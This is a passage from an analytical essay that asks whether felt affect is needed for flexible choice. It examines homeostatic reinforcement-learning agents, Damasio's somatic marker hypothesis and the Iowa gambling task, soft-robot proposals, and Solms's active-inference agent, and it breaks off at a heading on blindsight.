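Food can change from rewarding to punishing for an agent without the agent tasting it again. The agent needs only information about what a meal does to its body and what state its body is in.

This immediate switch depends on how the agent learns. An agent that had stored 2.92 as the value of eating would keep eating. The basic version of Keramati and Gutkin's model stores separate values for different internal states, so an agent that has never been thirsty has to learn what to do when it is. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that predicts the outcome of an action and then calculates the reward from its current needs. That version could change its goals the first time it was thirsty. It would adapt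 faster than rats did, because full rats kept working for pellets until they had eaten them while full.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much reward as possible also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 6, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If it halves its drive to 3 and then removes the rest, its rewards are 3 and 0.9 × 3, or 5.7 in total. If it waits one step and then removes the whole drive, its rewards are 0 and 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 in total. The first option earns more because the agent spends less time far from its set points. Without the discount, both options would earn 6, so the agent would gain nothing by reducing its drive sooner.

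The model also explains why the way an animal gets its water matters. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect of water from sensations in the mouth, before the water is absorbed, and calculates the reward from that estimate, so water that bypasses the mouth produces no reward. Someone who believed in the hedonic interface might say instead that the second group never felt the pleasure of drinking. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because bypassing the mouth removed both the pleasure and the sensory information.

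An agent of this kind can also act before it has a need. Keramati and Gutkin describe rats that repeatedly received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent also learned to warm itself at the signal, while its temperature was still normal, because this kept it closer to its set point later.

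Keramati and Gutkin say the model doesn't yet cover rewards without a set point, such as company or novelty. It also keeps the set points fixed, although they think shifts in set points might help explain addiction and obesity.

### Newer homeostatic agents

Researchers have since added other kinds of need. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes agents whose needs depend on their batteries and the clock. Their motivation signal is

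*M* = ξ₁(1 − *b*) + ξ₂τ

where *b* is the share of the battery that remains and τ measures the time deficit, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ determine how much each counts. If both weights are 0.5, an agent with 20% of its battery left and a time deficit of 0.6 has a signal of 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. As the signal rises, the agent penalises wasteful behaviour more heavily, and over time it uses its resources more efficiently while its learning remains stable. The paper calls this "affect-like modulation", but the signal is a weighted sum of two meter readings.

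*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes a design with a separate sub-agent for each bodily need. Each sub-agent learns how to meet its own need, and they compete to control what the agent does next. Such an agent can respond to changing needs without first adding them up into a single drive.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives agents a vulnerable body, much as Damasio recommends for self-maintaining machines, and tests when they help one another. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state as well as its own, but this wasn't enough to make it help. Agents helped only when a partner's poor state also worsened their own, so that helping reduced their own drive and increased their reward.

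### Has the feeling been replaced?

The calculation doesn't show that anyone feels the agent's bodily state. Drive reduction could still be what pleasure looks like from outside, in which case these agents have the feeling rather than a substitute for it. Food feels good to a hungry person and can become unpleasant to a full one, which matches the example. But the total drive can't be the whole feeling, since it is 6.08 in both states, and hunger and thirst feel different. The feeling could instead correspond to the complete state of the body, including which need is greater.

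Dickinson and Balleine think that feeling carries information to a planning system that can't otherwise get it. On their account, an engineered agent that calculates rewards directly from its needs doesn't need feeling, because the calculation supplies that information instead. Their theory could still be true of rats, whose brains may have no more direct route for the information.

A programmer could even copy the gap by letting the planning part of the program read only a stored value for pellets, not the agent's energy level. The program would update that value whenever the agent ate a pellet. A full agent would keep pressing for pellets until it had eaten some while full, and would then stop, as the rats did. We would have no more reason to think it felt anything than we had with the simulated rat that added up food, cold and danger. Incentive learning in a robot would therefore not be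 evidence of a felt interface, even if incentive learning in rats depends on one.

An agent doesn't need the gap to be free from its current needs, which might otherwise have been a reason to copy it. The agent can predict its future drive instead. If it predicts that it will be hungry tomorrow, it can collect food while it is full, just as Keramati and Gutkin's agent warmed itself before it was cold.

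## Damasio on feeling, decision and self-maintaining machines

Dickinson and Balleine give feeling one narrow role in flexible choice, which is to supply the planning system with a food's current value to the body. Antonio Damasio gives feeling a much larger role. He thinks feelings keep complex animals alive, help people make decisions about money and friends, and are the source of consciousness. He has also helped design machines meant to have something like feelings.

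### Emotions and feelings

For Damasio, an emotion is mainly a change in the body, such as a racing heart or a tightening gut, and a feeling is the conscious experience of the body's state. An emotion can therefore occur without a feeling. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, explains that a bodily change stays unconscious if the person doesn't attend to it, but it may still influence what they do.

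His later work concentrates on what he calls homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and pain. Closer To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* describes them as continuously representing how far the body is from its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin's "drive" is also a distance from an ideal state, but homeostatic feelings are conscious.

In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that regulation doesn't always need consciousness, since bacteria regulate themselves without knowing what they are doing. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026), a review of Damasio's latest book, explains his view that we have to be conscious of hunger or cold to act on it, and would otherwise starve or freeze. Someone who feels chilly can put on a sweater, whereas an automatic response such as shivering is more limited.

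However, putting on a sweater requires only that the brain's planning system have the information that the body is cold, and Keramati and Gutkin's agents use such information without anyone assuming that they feel it. Damasio's example of suffocation has the same problem. He says that the brainstem detects a lack of oxygen and makes the person agitated, which may help them find air. The detection and the agitation already explain the gasping, so the terrible feeling adds nothing to the explanation. In animals, the information may still reach the planning system as a feeling, as it does on Dickinson and Balleine's account.

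### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's best-known theory began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. Many had been intelligent and successful, but after the damage they had trouble planning a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money. Their memory, language, logic and IQ scores were still normal. In many situations they expressed and felt less emotion than expected, and Damasio suspected this was partly why they made bad decisions.

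Suppose a man was upset when a cousin never repaid a loan. On Damasio's theory, the man's ventromedial cortex stores a link between that sort of situation and the bodily state that went with it. When the cousin asks for another loan, the man remembers the facts, and the link brings back some of the bodily state. His heart may speed up, or the brain regions that map his body may act as if it had sped up. Either way, the state marks the loan as a bad idea. Damasio calls this signal a somatic marker, after the Greek word for body.

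Markers save time by removing options before anyone reasons about them. A person with six errands can do them in 720 different orders. If a marker rules out starting with any of four of them, only 240 orders are left. Damasio thinks without markers all the options look about equally good, so the patients either reason slowly and make mistakes or choose on impulse.

A marker can be conscious, as when someone has a gut feeling about a deal, but Damasio says it can also work unconsciously, for example by changing the release of dopamine. The hypothesis is that good decisions need evaluation involving the body or the brain's map of it, not that anyone has to feel that evaluation.

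### The Iowa gambling task

To test the hypothesis, Damasio and his colleagues used a card game that became known as the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also impose a fine. The player doesn't know in advance how the decks differ or when the game will end.

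| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, then gradually moved towards C and D and settled on them about halfway through the game. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

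The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to show strong responses in the few seconds before choosing from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients showed no response before choosing, although they responded normally when they lost money.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) describes a version of the game in which the researchers interrupted players to ask what they knew. Healthy players seemed to choose well, and to respond ahead of risky choices, before they could say which decks were risky. Some patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does.

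If that is right, the gambling task is evidence that evaluation can work without being felt. A program can also learn the game without a body. Suppose it uses the reward-prediction-error rule, starts with a value of 0 for deck B and corrects that value by a fifth of each error. In the card order in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B's first eight cards each win $100, which raises the stored value to about 83. The ninth card wins $100 but loses $1,250, which lowers the value to about −163. From then on, the program has a warning about deck B before it chooses, as Damasio's healthy players did.

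### What the players knew

Open questions can miss much of what people know. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions, such as "Tell me how you feel about this game." The other rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one. Both groups answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten more.

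The original questions gave similar results to before. But when asked the detailed questions, most players could identify one of the two best decks from the first time they were asked, and they identified one more reliably than they chose one. All but two of the players who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. One of the two seemed to be choosing at random, and the other had given good reasons in words. Maia and McClelland judged each choice by the results the player had seen so far, because decks A and B really are ahead at the start.

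Another possible explanation for the skin responses is uncertainty. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players responded more strongly before choosing from the good ones. Defenders of the hypothesis suggested that the response marked bad decks in the first game and good decks in the second. That is possible, but then skin conductance alone can't show whether the player should take a card or avoid it.

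Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that the theory's main claim is that emotional signals help people use their knowledge, whether or not they are aware of the signals. They say the theory never depended on what players know about the decks. They point to the patients who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them, and ask why those patients had no skin responses if knowledge produces them.

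Their distinction between knowing about a deck and being aware of a marker is fair. Maia and McClelland also accept that players who could report the right strategy may not have used that knowledge when choosing. But their experiment removes the best reason for thinking that an unconscious signal must have guided the players. It isn't evidence for a felt signal either, because a player can know that deck B loses money without feeling anything about it.

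### What the patients have lost

The patients' trouble may come from the order of the cards. The bad decks, A and B, start well, so a player has to drop an early preference for them, much as an animal does in reversal learning. Maia and McClelland (2005) cite an experiment by Fellows and Farah, who shuffled the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients still lacked somatic markers, as the hypothesis implies, they learned which decks to choose without them.

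Bechara and colleagues reply that reversal learning itself needs an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland think a more direct route is more likely. The ventromedial cortex connects to the striatum, which helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal learning. A signal could travel along this route without passing through the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* makes a similar objection to Damasio's example of a squirrel that sees a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". The squirrel's brain evaluates the cat before the body reacts, so the brain could start the escape at once.

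None of this evidence suggests that the patients had lost all feeling. Their skin conductance responded to loud noises and to losing money, but not to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. They also moved away from a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players did, though they went back sooner and more often. Damasio thinks they can't bring back the bodily state that goes with a complex situation or an imagined future. They seem to have lost much of their ability to use emotion in planning, along with some of the feelings that complex situations normally produce, though we can't tell from skin conductance how a loss felt to them.

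So the patients aren't an example of animal-level flexibility without affect. They also don't show that losing affect causes inflexibility, because the damage may have removed an unfelt evaluation along with the affect, as in pain asymbolia.

### People without pain or drive

Congenital insensitivity to pain comes closer to removing a kind of affect. People with the condition have never felt pain, usually because a mutation stops the nerves that detect injury from working properly. They can learn, plan and hold jobs. But as children they often bite their tongues and lips, burn themselves or walk on broken bones, and as adults many have badly damaged joints. They can partly compensate by following rules, such as checking their skin for wounds every day.

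This is strong evidence that people need something that pain normally provides. It doesn't show whether they need the feeling itself, because most of these people lack the warning signal as well. A robot could have damage sensors that made it protect an injured leg at once, without having to remember to check. People who can't feel pain still have fear, hunger and pleasure, which may guide much of their other behaviour.

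Damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, can cause a severe loss of motivation. Some patients with this damage sit for hours without doing anything, say their minds are empty and don't seem troubled by it. When someone prompts them, they can still hold a conversation, solve problems and score normally on intelligence tests. Their emotions are often flat, which might seem to support the idea that without feeling, nothing is worth doing.

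But the missing part may be the link between evaluation and action. In grip-strength tests, such patients can squeeze harder when told to, but they don't do so to win more money, even though their skin conductance still responds to the money. They apparently evaluate the reward without turning the evaluation into effort. We can't conclude that restoring a feeling would get them moving, or that a machine with a working link between values and actions would need a feeling.

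### Machines with something to lose

Damasio's ideas about the body led him to propose a kind of robot. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) first object that the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves out whose goals they are. A chess program pursues a goal that its programmer chose, and losing does it no harm. Man and Damasio want machines whose other goals all serve their own survival.

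Such a machine would need a body that could come to harm. Man and Damasio draw on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, and on work on artificial skins that locate damage to themselves and electronics that repair themselves. The robot would monitor its condition and act to keep it within a safe range. Man and Damasio expect this to give the robot "equivalents to feeling" and help it cope with more environments. They also want to use such robots to study consciousness.

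An "equivalent" could be an experience or an unfelt signal that does the same job. If it is unfelt, the proposal is for a more thorough homeostatic agent, and engineers could accept it without taking a view on consciousness. If it is an experience, Man and Damasio need a reason to think that a vulnerable body produces one. Hardly anyone thinks that a phone feels tired when it dims its screen because the battery is low, although dimming also protects its ability to keep working.

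### A network that sets its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small part of this idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits also changed the network's learning rate, which is the size of the correction it makes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. The network could accept or reject a digit's effect.

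The published pseudocode makes this decision in a few steps, with 100 images as the suggested interval:

1. At every hundredth image, the network guesses which digit it is looking at.
2. If the guess is 5 or more, the program considers raising the learning rate by a fixed step, and otherwise it considers lowering it.
3. It trains one simulated copy of the network on the last 100 images at the new rate and another at the current rate.
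4. It adopts the new rate if that copy classifies the images more accurately.

The researchers changed the task by swapping labels. For example, every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9, and every 9 as a 0. A higher learning rate helps when swaps are frequent. If a stored value has just become wrong and the program corrects it by 0.5% of the remaining error each time, about 61% of the error remains after 100 corrections. At 5%, less than 1% remains. When the task is stable, though, large corrections make a network overreact to unusual examples.

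Man and colleagues compared the self-regulating network, over 20 replicates, with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about ten swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network did similarly well with pictures of clothing.

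The network adjusted its learning rate mostly in one direction, unlike a body that keeps its temperature stable. When periods of rapid swapping alternated with quiet ones, it raised the rate in the rapid periods and hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain why it did relatively poorly in later quiet periods.

The result supports the claim that a system can adapt better if it adjusts how it learns. How much better is uncertain, because Man and colleagues did not compare their method with ADAM, a widely used program that automatically adapts the size of a network's corrections, or with similar methods. They argue that such methods rely on past corrections that would be out of date after a swap, but they also cite mixed results from work on that problem. A constant learning rate higher than the 0.005 at which all the networks started might also have closed some of the gap.

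The experiment is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues say that a network that misidentifies a digit can also misjudge the digit's effect on it, which gives it a stake in being right. In the pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the network's guess, not on the actual digit. The guess only decides whether the program tests a higher or a lower rate, and the program tests exactly the change it may then adopt, so a wrong guess never brings an unexpected harm. Choosing the direction by coin toss and then running the same test might work about as well. The network with the random rate doesn't rule this out, because it changed its rate without testing first.

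Man and colleagues describe the network as having to answer a question like "How does this object make me feel?" The program computes the answer by comparing two accuracy scores. Nothing in the experiment depends on the network feeling anything, though someone could still believe that it feels something.

### Damasio's position in 2026

Damasio has become more confident about the role of feeling in consciousness. *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* (2024) proposes that mammals become conscious by continuously generating feelings of the body's interior and combining them with images of the world from their own point of view. In 1996 he stressed the areas of the cortex that map the body, but in the 2026 interview with Nautilus he traces feelings to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. His main evidence is that every patient he and his colleagues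 studied who had completely lost consciousness had brainstem damage.

The brainstem also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so these patients may have lost consciousness because that function was damaged. We can't learn from them what a person who was awake but had no feelings could do.

Damasio is now more reserved about machines than the title of his 2019 paper with Man might suggest. He told Nautilus that a robot with a vulnerable body could develop consciousness, but "not like our consciousness". Someone can switch a robot off or destroy it with an axe, he said, but it isn't born, doesn't grow and decline, and doesn't get hungry. He agreed that engineers could program a robot to decay. In his view, language models can't have such feelings because they have no body. Cooperman quotes him as saying that artificial minds "have nothing to lose".

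These remarks are about whether a machine could be conscious, and they don't limit how flexibly an unconscious machine could behave. Damasio's *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, the book Cooperman reviewed, presents consciousness as a natural solution to the problem of regulating complex, vulnerable organisms. To show that engineers need it too, Damasio would have to identify a task that a machine could do only if it felt information about its body, where having the same information without feeling it would not be enough.

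## Exploring under uncertainty: Solms's artificial agent

Mark Solms thinks that some tasks require feeling, namely those where an animal has to find out what to do because none of its usual responses work. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a software agent they are developing to explore this idea, and argue that such an agent could plausibly feel something.

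### Choosing in a burning building

Like Damasio, Solms starts from homeostasis. Evolution has given animals reflexes and instincts that keep their bodies within safe limits under the conditions their ancestors usually met. Breathing, for example, normally keeps the gases in an animal's blood in balance. In a burning building it no longer does, because the air contains too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. Solms and colleagues imagine a population of animals trapped inside. Without feelings, the animals would behave more and more randomly, and only the few that happened to do the right thing would survive. An animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether it is doing better or worse while there is still time to act. If the feeling gets worse in one corridor, the animal can turn back and try another.

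Solms and colleagues also think that feeling reflects which need has priority. Someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it, unless the need becomes acute. In their view, we feel only the needs we are unsure how to meet, and the body handles the others automatically.

The example is a good reason to think that an animal in a new situation needs some measure of how well it is doing. But a robot with a carbon dioxide meter could keep going while the reading fell and turn back when it rose. Its designer would have to specify that carbon dioxide is bad, but evolution did the same for the animal, so both have only the route left to work out. Solms and colleagues compare animals that have a felt signal with animals that have no signal, and leave out animals that have an unfelt one.

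In the podcast interview PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), Solms argues that seeing, remembering and deciding can all happen unconsciously but that feeling can't, because an unfelt feeling wouldn't be a feeling. That follows from the meaning of the word "feeling", but the robot's meter would do the same job in the building whatever we called it. Solms denies that his point is only about words, and cites evidence that the brainstem produces both feelings and consciousness. This evidence concerns where human feelings come from, so it doesn't show that the robot would fail to get out of the building.

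### Expected free energy

Solms's agent lives in a simulated world and has three competing needs. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which these are food, water and oxygen. The agent moves around a grid of 36 squares. Drinking puts it under water, where its oxygen falls by two levels per step, and on land it regains only one level per step. It dies if its food, water or oxygen gets too low.

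The agent has no direct access to its body or its world. A separate part of the program tracks both, sends the agent a limited set of signals, and receives only its actions in return. Solms and colleagues call this boundary a Markov blanket. In the version with oxygen, the agent has the map but must estimate its hunger, thirst and shortage of air from unreliable signals.

To decide what to do, the agent gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, and usually follows the plan with the lowest score. The score comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make what it senses match what it predicts. Preferences count as predictions, so an agent that prefers to be well fed predicts the signals of being well fed and acts to make them come true. For a plan π, the expected free energy is

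*G*(π) = *D*KL[*Q*(*o*|π) ‖ *P*C(*o*)] + E[*H*(*P*(*o*|*s*))]

The first term is called risk. It measures how far the signals *o* that the agent expects from the plan, *Q*, differ from the signals it prefers, *P*C. The second term, ambiguity, measures how unreliable those signals would be as a guide to the true state *s* of the body and the world. Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, the formula is equivalent to

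−*G* = expected preference + expected information gain

A plan therefore scores well if it leads to preferred signals, if it reduces the agent's uncertainty, or both.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is spring or autumn. It can go to a bush that has berries in both seasons, or climb a hill that has no food but from which it can see which season it is. The agent learns nothing at the bush, so the value of going there is just the preference score for food, which rises with hunger. The hill has a preference score of 0, so its value is the information gain. If the agent gives spring a probability of *p*, the gain is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

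| Agent's state | Value of the bush | Value of the hill | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly hungry, seasons equally likely | 0.30 | 0.69 | Hill |
| Slightly hungry, 95% sure of the season | 0.30 | 0.20 | Bush |
| Very hungry, seasons equally likely | 2.00 | 0.69 | Bush |

So the agent explores when it has a lot to learn and little need for food. It doesn't always take the better-scoring option, because the program turns the scores into probabilities. With the setting from *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), the hill's lead of 0.39 in the first row would make the agent over 500 times as likely to choose the hill as the bush.

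The hill and the seasons come from an earlier agent, described in *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025). It lived on a grid of 100 squares with food, water and a place to sleep, whose locations changed with four hidden seasons. The agent died if it went 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep, and it had to learn where everything was in each season. After finding food, it often went straight up the hill to see which season it was, and so learned when to expect food there again. By the 40th trial it survived for about 41 steps on average, compared with 30 for a similar agent that planned only for reward. When the agents already knew where everything was in each season, the reward-only agent did better than one that used expected free energy, probably because the one using expected free energy went to the hill too often.

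This earlier agent always had exact information about how long it had gone without food, water and sleep. It explored well without the uncertainty about its own needs that Solms and colleagues now consider important for feeling.

### The place-preference test

Solms and colleagues want other researchers to agree on tests for feeling in advance, so that nobody can demand stronger evidence after the agent passes. In 2024, experts on animal and artificial consciousness met in Kathmandu and held a straw poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. The invited participants included Solms and Walter Veit. Hedonic place preference won, although Solms and colleagues stress that the poll was informal and doesn't prove this is the best test.

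If an experimenter always feeds a fish at one end of its tank, the fish will spend more time there. Instincts that lead fish to food could explain this. In the hedonic version of the experiment, the experimenter provides a drug with no nutritional value, such as cocaine or morphine. Zebrafish come to prefer the place where they get the drug. They can't have evolved to look for cocaine, so Solms and colleagues find it reasonable to conclude that the fish like or want the feeling it produces.

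The reward-prediction-error rule could also explain this. If the drug acts directly on the brain's learning signal, as though a reward had arrived, the value of the place will rise whether or not the fish enjoys anything.

Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that their agent merely has a hijacked reward signal, and they reply that one could describe human addiction in the same way. That is true, but people can also tell us that a drug feels good. Zebrafish can't, but they have separate brain circuits for eating out of hunger and eating for taste, and in people eating for taste goes with pleasure. This gives us some reason to suspect that zebrafish have feelings before we run the test, and we don't have this reason for the agent.

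In the agent's version of the test, one place would give off signals that used to mean the agent was about to meet a need but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would infer a chance to meet that need, prioritise it and keep going to the place until the unmet need became strong enough to outweigh the misleading signals. A search in early December 2026 found no published result. Solms told PRISM in 2025 that he would expect the agent to pass some of the core tests within three to five years.

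Passing the test might not tell us much about liking, because the agent would go to the place falsely believing that it would meet a need there. As Solms and colleagues point out, people often eat chocolate when they aren't short of sugar, and they can do so without believing that they are. The agent would be more like a robot tortoise with a low battery that enters a hutch with a lamp but no charger.

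Solms and colleagues concede that an agent without feelings could also pass the test if a faulty sensor indicated that cocaine was nutritious. It would soon run out of fuel, but it would still have shown the preference. They conclude that deciding whether an agent feels requires examining its mechanism, and that a simpler situation would then do just as well. They think an agent may already feel something if it is pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer how it is doing.

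### From needs to feeling

According to Solms and colleagues, the agent's needs have the features that make up a feeling. They are good or bad for the agent, they differ in kind, and the most important one gets priority. The agent also has to infer them from its own point of view. Solms and colleagues conclude that "there must be something it is like to be such a system".

"Subjective" can mean that something is good or bad for a particular system, or that the system experiences it. Solms and colleagues call valence subjective because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe. A drought is likewise bad for a tree but not for the universe, and few people conclude that the tree feels it. Solms and colleagues say that they use such terms in a deflationary sense, and the needs are subjective in that sense, but their conclusion requires that the system experience them.

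They add that swapping pleasure and pain would lead to fatal choices, whereas swapping the experiences of red and green would not change behaviour. But they concede in a footnote that this shows only what an affect must be like if it is conscious.

The claim that needs differ in kind is meant to explain why hunger doesn't feel like thirst. Solms and colleagues argue that an animal can't just add its needs together. If an animal in the burning building scored 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation, it could lower the total by avoiding the flames and then die from lack of air.

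They are right about simple sums, but a single number doesn't have to be a sum. Suppose an agent's food, water and oxygen each have a level from 0 to 10. An agent with levels of 10, 10 and 0 is dead, yet its total of 20 is higher than the 18 of a living agent with three 6s. Multiplying the levels instead gives 0 for the dead agent and 216 for the living one. Hodson and colleagues solved the problem with a penalty of 500 whenever any one need went unmet for too long.

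So a program has to record each need separately, but it can still combine them into one number when it chooses. Solms and colleagues accept this in another footnote. Their agent compares plans by expected free energy, a single number that it calculates from a model that keeps the needs separate. The agent in *Interoceptive Attention* even ranks its needs on one scale, by how far each has fallen as a fraction of its range. If it has lost four-fifths of its food and four-fifths of its water, the needs tie, and the program picks whichever comes first in its list.

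Solms and colleagues suggest that the different qualities of experience may have evolved from differences in kind between needs. They compare the needs to weight and height, which differ in quality and not just in amount. But a system can presumably keep such quantities separate without experiencing them, as a spreadsheet does when it stores weight and height in different columns. The argument may explain why a creature with feelings has several kinds of them, but it doesn't show that a system with several kinds of need has feelings.

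Grimbly and colleagues found that the agent survived 20% of trials when each of its inner signals was correct 65% of the time. When the program made the signal for the most urgent need 90% reliable and the others about 57% reliable, the agent survived 41%. When the program instead made the signal for the least urgent need more reliable, the agent did worse than when all signals were treated equally. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from attending to its most urgent need, but to prioritise that need, the program only had to find the largest of a few numbers and change how reliable the signals were.

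*Two Routes* compared this method with another way of giving a need priority, strengthening the agent's preference for whatever would meet it. On average, the agent got through 56% of an episode with neither method, 83% with sharper signals, 67% with stronger preferences and 94% with both. The gain from stronger preferences alone was too uncertain to count as an improvement. If giving a need priority is part of feeling it, Solms and colleagues should be able to say whether both methods count as part of feeling.

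Solms's theory might favour the sharper signals, because it links valence to confidence. Timmer (2024), in *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, built a simulated microscopic animal that had to balance food against temperature, using an earlier version of the theory in which rising confidence is pleasant and falling confidence is unpleasant. Taken literally, that can't be right for people, since someone whose biopsy confirms a cancer is more certain but feels worse. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by identifying affect with changes in the agent's confidence that it will survive. But that confidence is a form of evaluation, an estimate of how well things are going, and we still need a reason to think that the agent feels it.

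Solms and colleagues find that reason mainly in the Markov blanket. The agent has access only to its own model of its needs, which can be wrong, and they take this to give it a point of view. But a car with a stuck fuel gauge also has a wrong reading. They could reply that the car has no competing needs, no uncertainty and no choices to make, so their case depends on the agent having all the features together.

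That is a fair reply, and the features together resemble an animal more closely than any one of them does. But Solms and colleagues say that a feeling is a state with all these features, without explaining why combining them should produce experience. This is an identity claim like Berg's, and it faces the same difficulty, because we have no independent way to check whether the agent feels anything. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough. If he is right, software could have all these features without feeling anything.

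### Exploring by counting

Standard methods also make agents explore. One of the most common adds a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried:

score = average reward + *c*√(ln *t* / *N*)

Here *t* is the number of choices so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has tried this option, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *c* is 1 and the agent has made 100 choices. It has tried one cup 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The first cup scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the agent tries the second cup despite its lower average. The second cup's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it. If its average stays at 0.4, the agent goes back to the first cup after 16 more tries.

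Other methods reward novelty. Some active inference agents also have a novelty term, which favours actions likely to change what the agent has learned about how its world works. Hodson and colleagues describe this term as functionally similar to curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning.

An agent that plans ahead can explore without a bonus for exploring. Suppose that food worth 10 is in one of two patches, and the agent has time to visit only one. If it guesses, it gets 5 on average. If it first climbs a hill from which it can see the food, and the climb uses up 1, it gets 9. An agent that only maximises food will therefore climb the hill. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), active inference also reduces to conventional reinforcement learning and control theory if we ignore uncertainty about hidden states.

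They can still lead to different behaviour. In Hodson and colleagues' experiment, the counting bonus treated the hill like any other rarely visited place, whereas expected free energy gave it extra value because the agent could learn the season there. Adding the counting bonus to the reward-only agent shortened its survival from about 30 steps to 28. Expected free energy worked better in that world, but exploring more efficiently isn't evidence of feeling.

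Solms and colleagues could say that a counting agent lacks competing needs and a Markov blanket. But a programmer could give it several needs, as Keramati and Gutkin did, along with unreliable signals about them and a bonus that depends on which need is most urgent. If this agent would feel its uncertainty, then Solms's theory implies that many programs besides his own have feelings. If it wouldn't, Solms and colleagues have to explain why uncertainty is felt when an agent calculates expected information but not when it counts visits.

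In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Solms and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't adjust its behaviour by representing its uncertainty, although they write elsewhere that it "palpates" this uncertainty. The uncertainty is just a property of the agent's beliefs, which are probability distributions that change when new signals arrive. This makes it harder to argue that the agent feels uncertain. A defender could say that feeling uncertain means being in such a state, not observing it. But they would then need to explain why this state is felt when so many other probability distributions in computers presumably aren't.

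Testing people could help show which kind of uncertainty affects human feelings. Solms told PRISM that his team was developing a virtual-reality version of the agent's world, where participants would face similar problems and report how they felt. An unvisited hill and an unvisited empty corner would have the same counting bonus, but only the hill would reveal the season. If people felt more drawn to the hill, and felt less uneasy once they knew the season, their feelings would fit expected information better than visit counts. That would support Solms's account of human feeling, but it would not show whether a program that calculated expected information felt anything.

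## Seeing and valuing without awareness in humans

Unlike rats or Solms's agent, people can report what they are aware of. Researchers have therefore looked for people who use information well while denying any awareness of it, among patients with damaged vision and healthy people shown pictures too briefly to notice them.

### Blindsight

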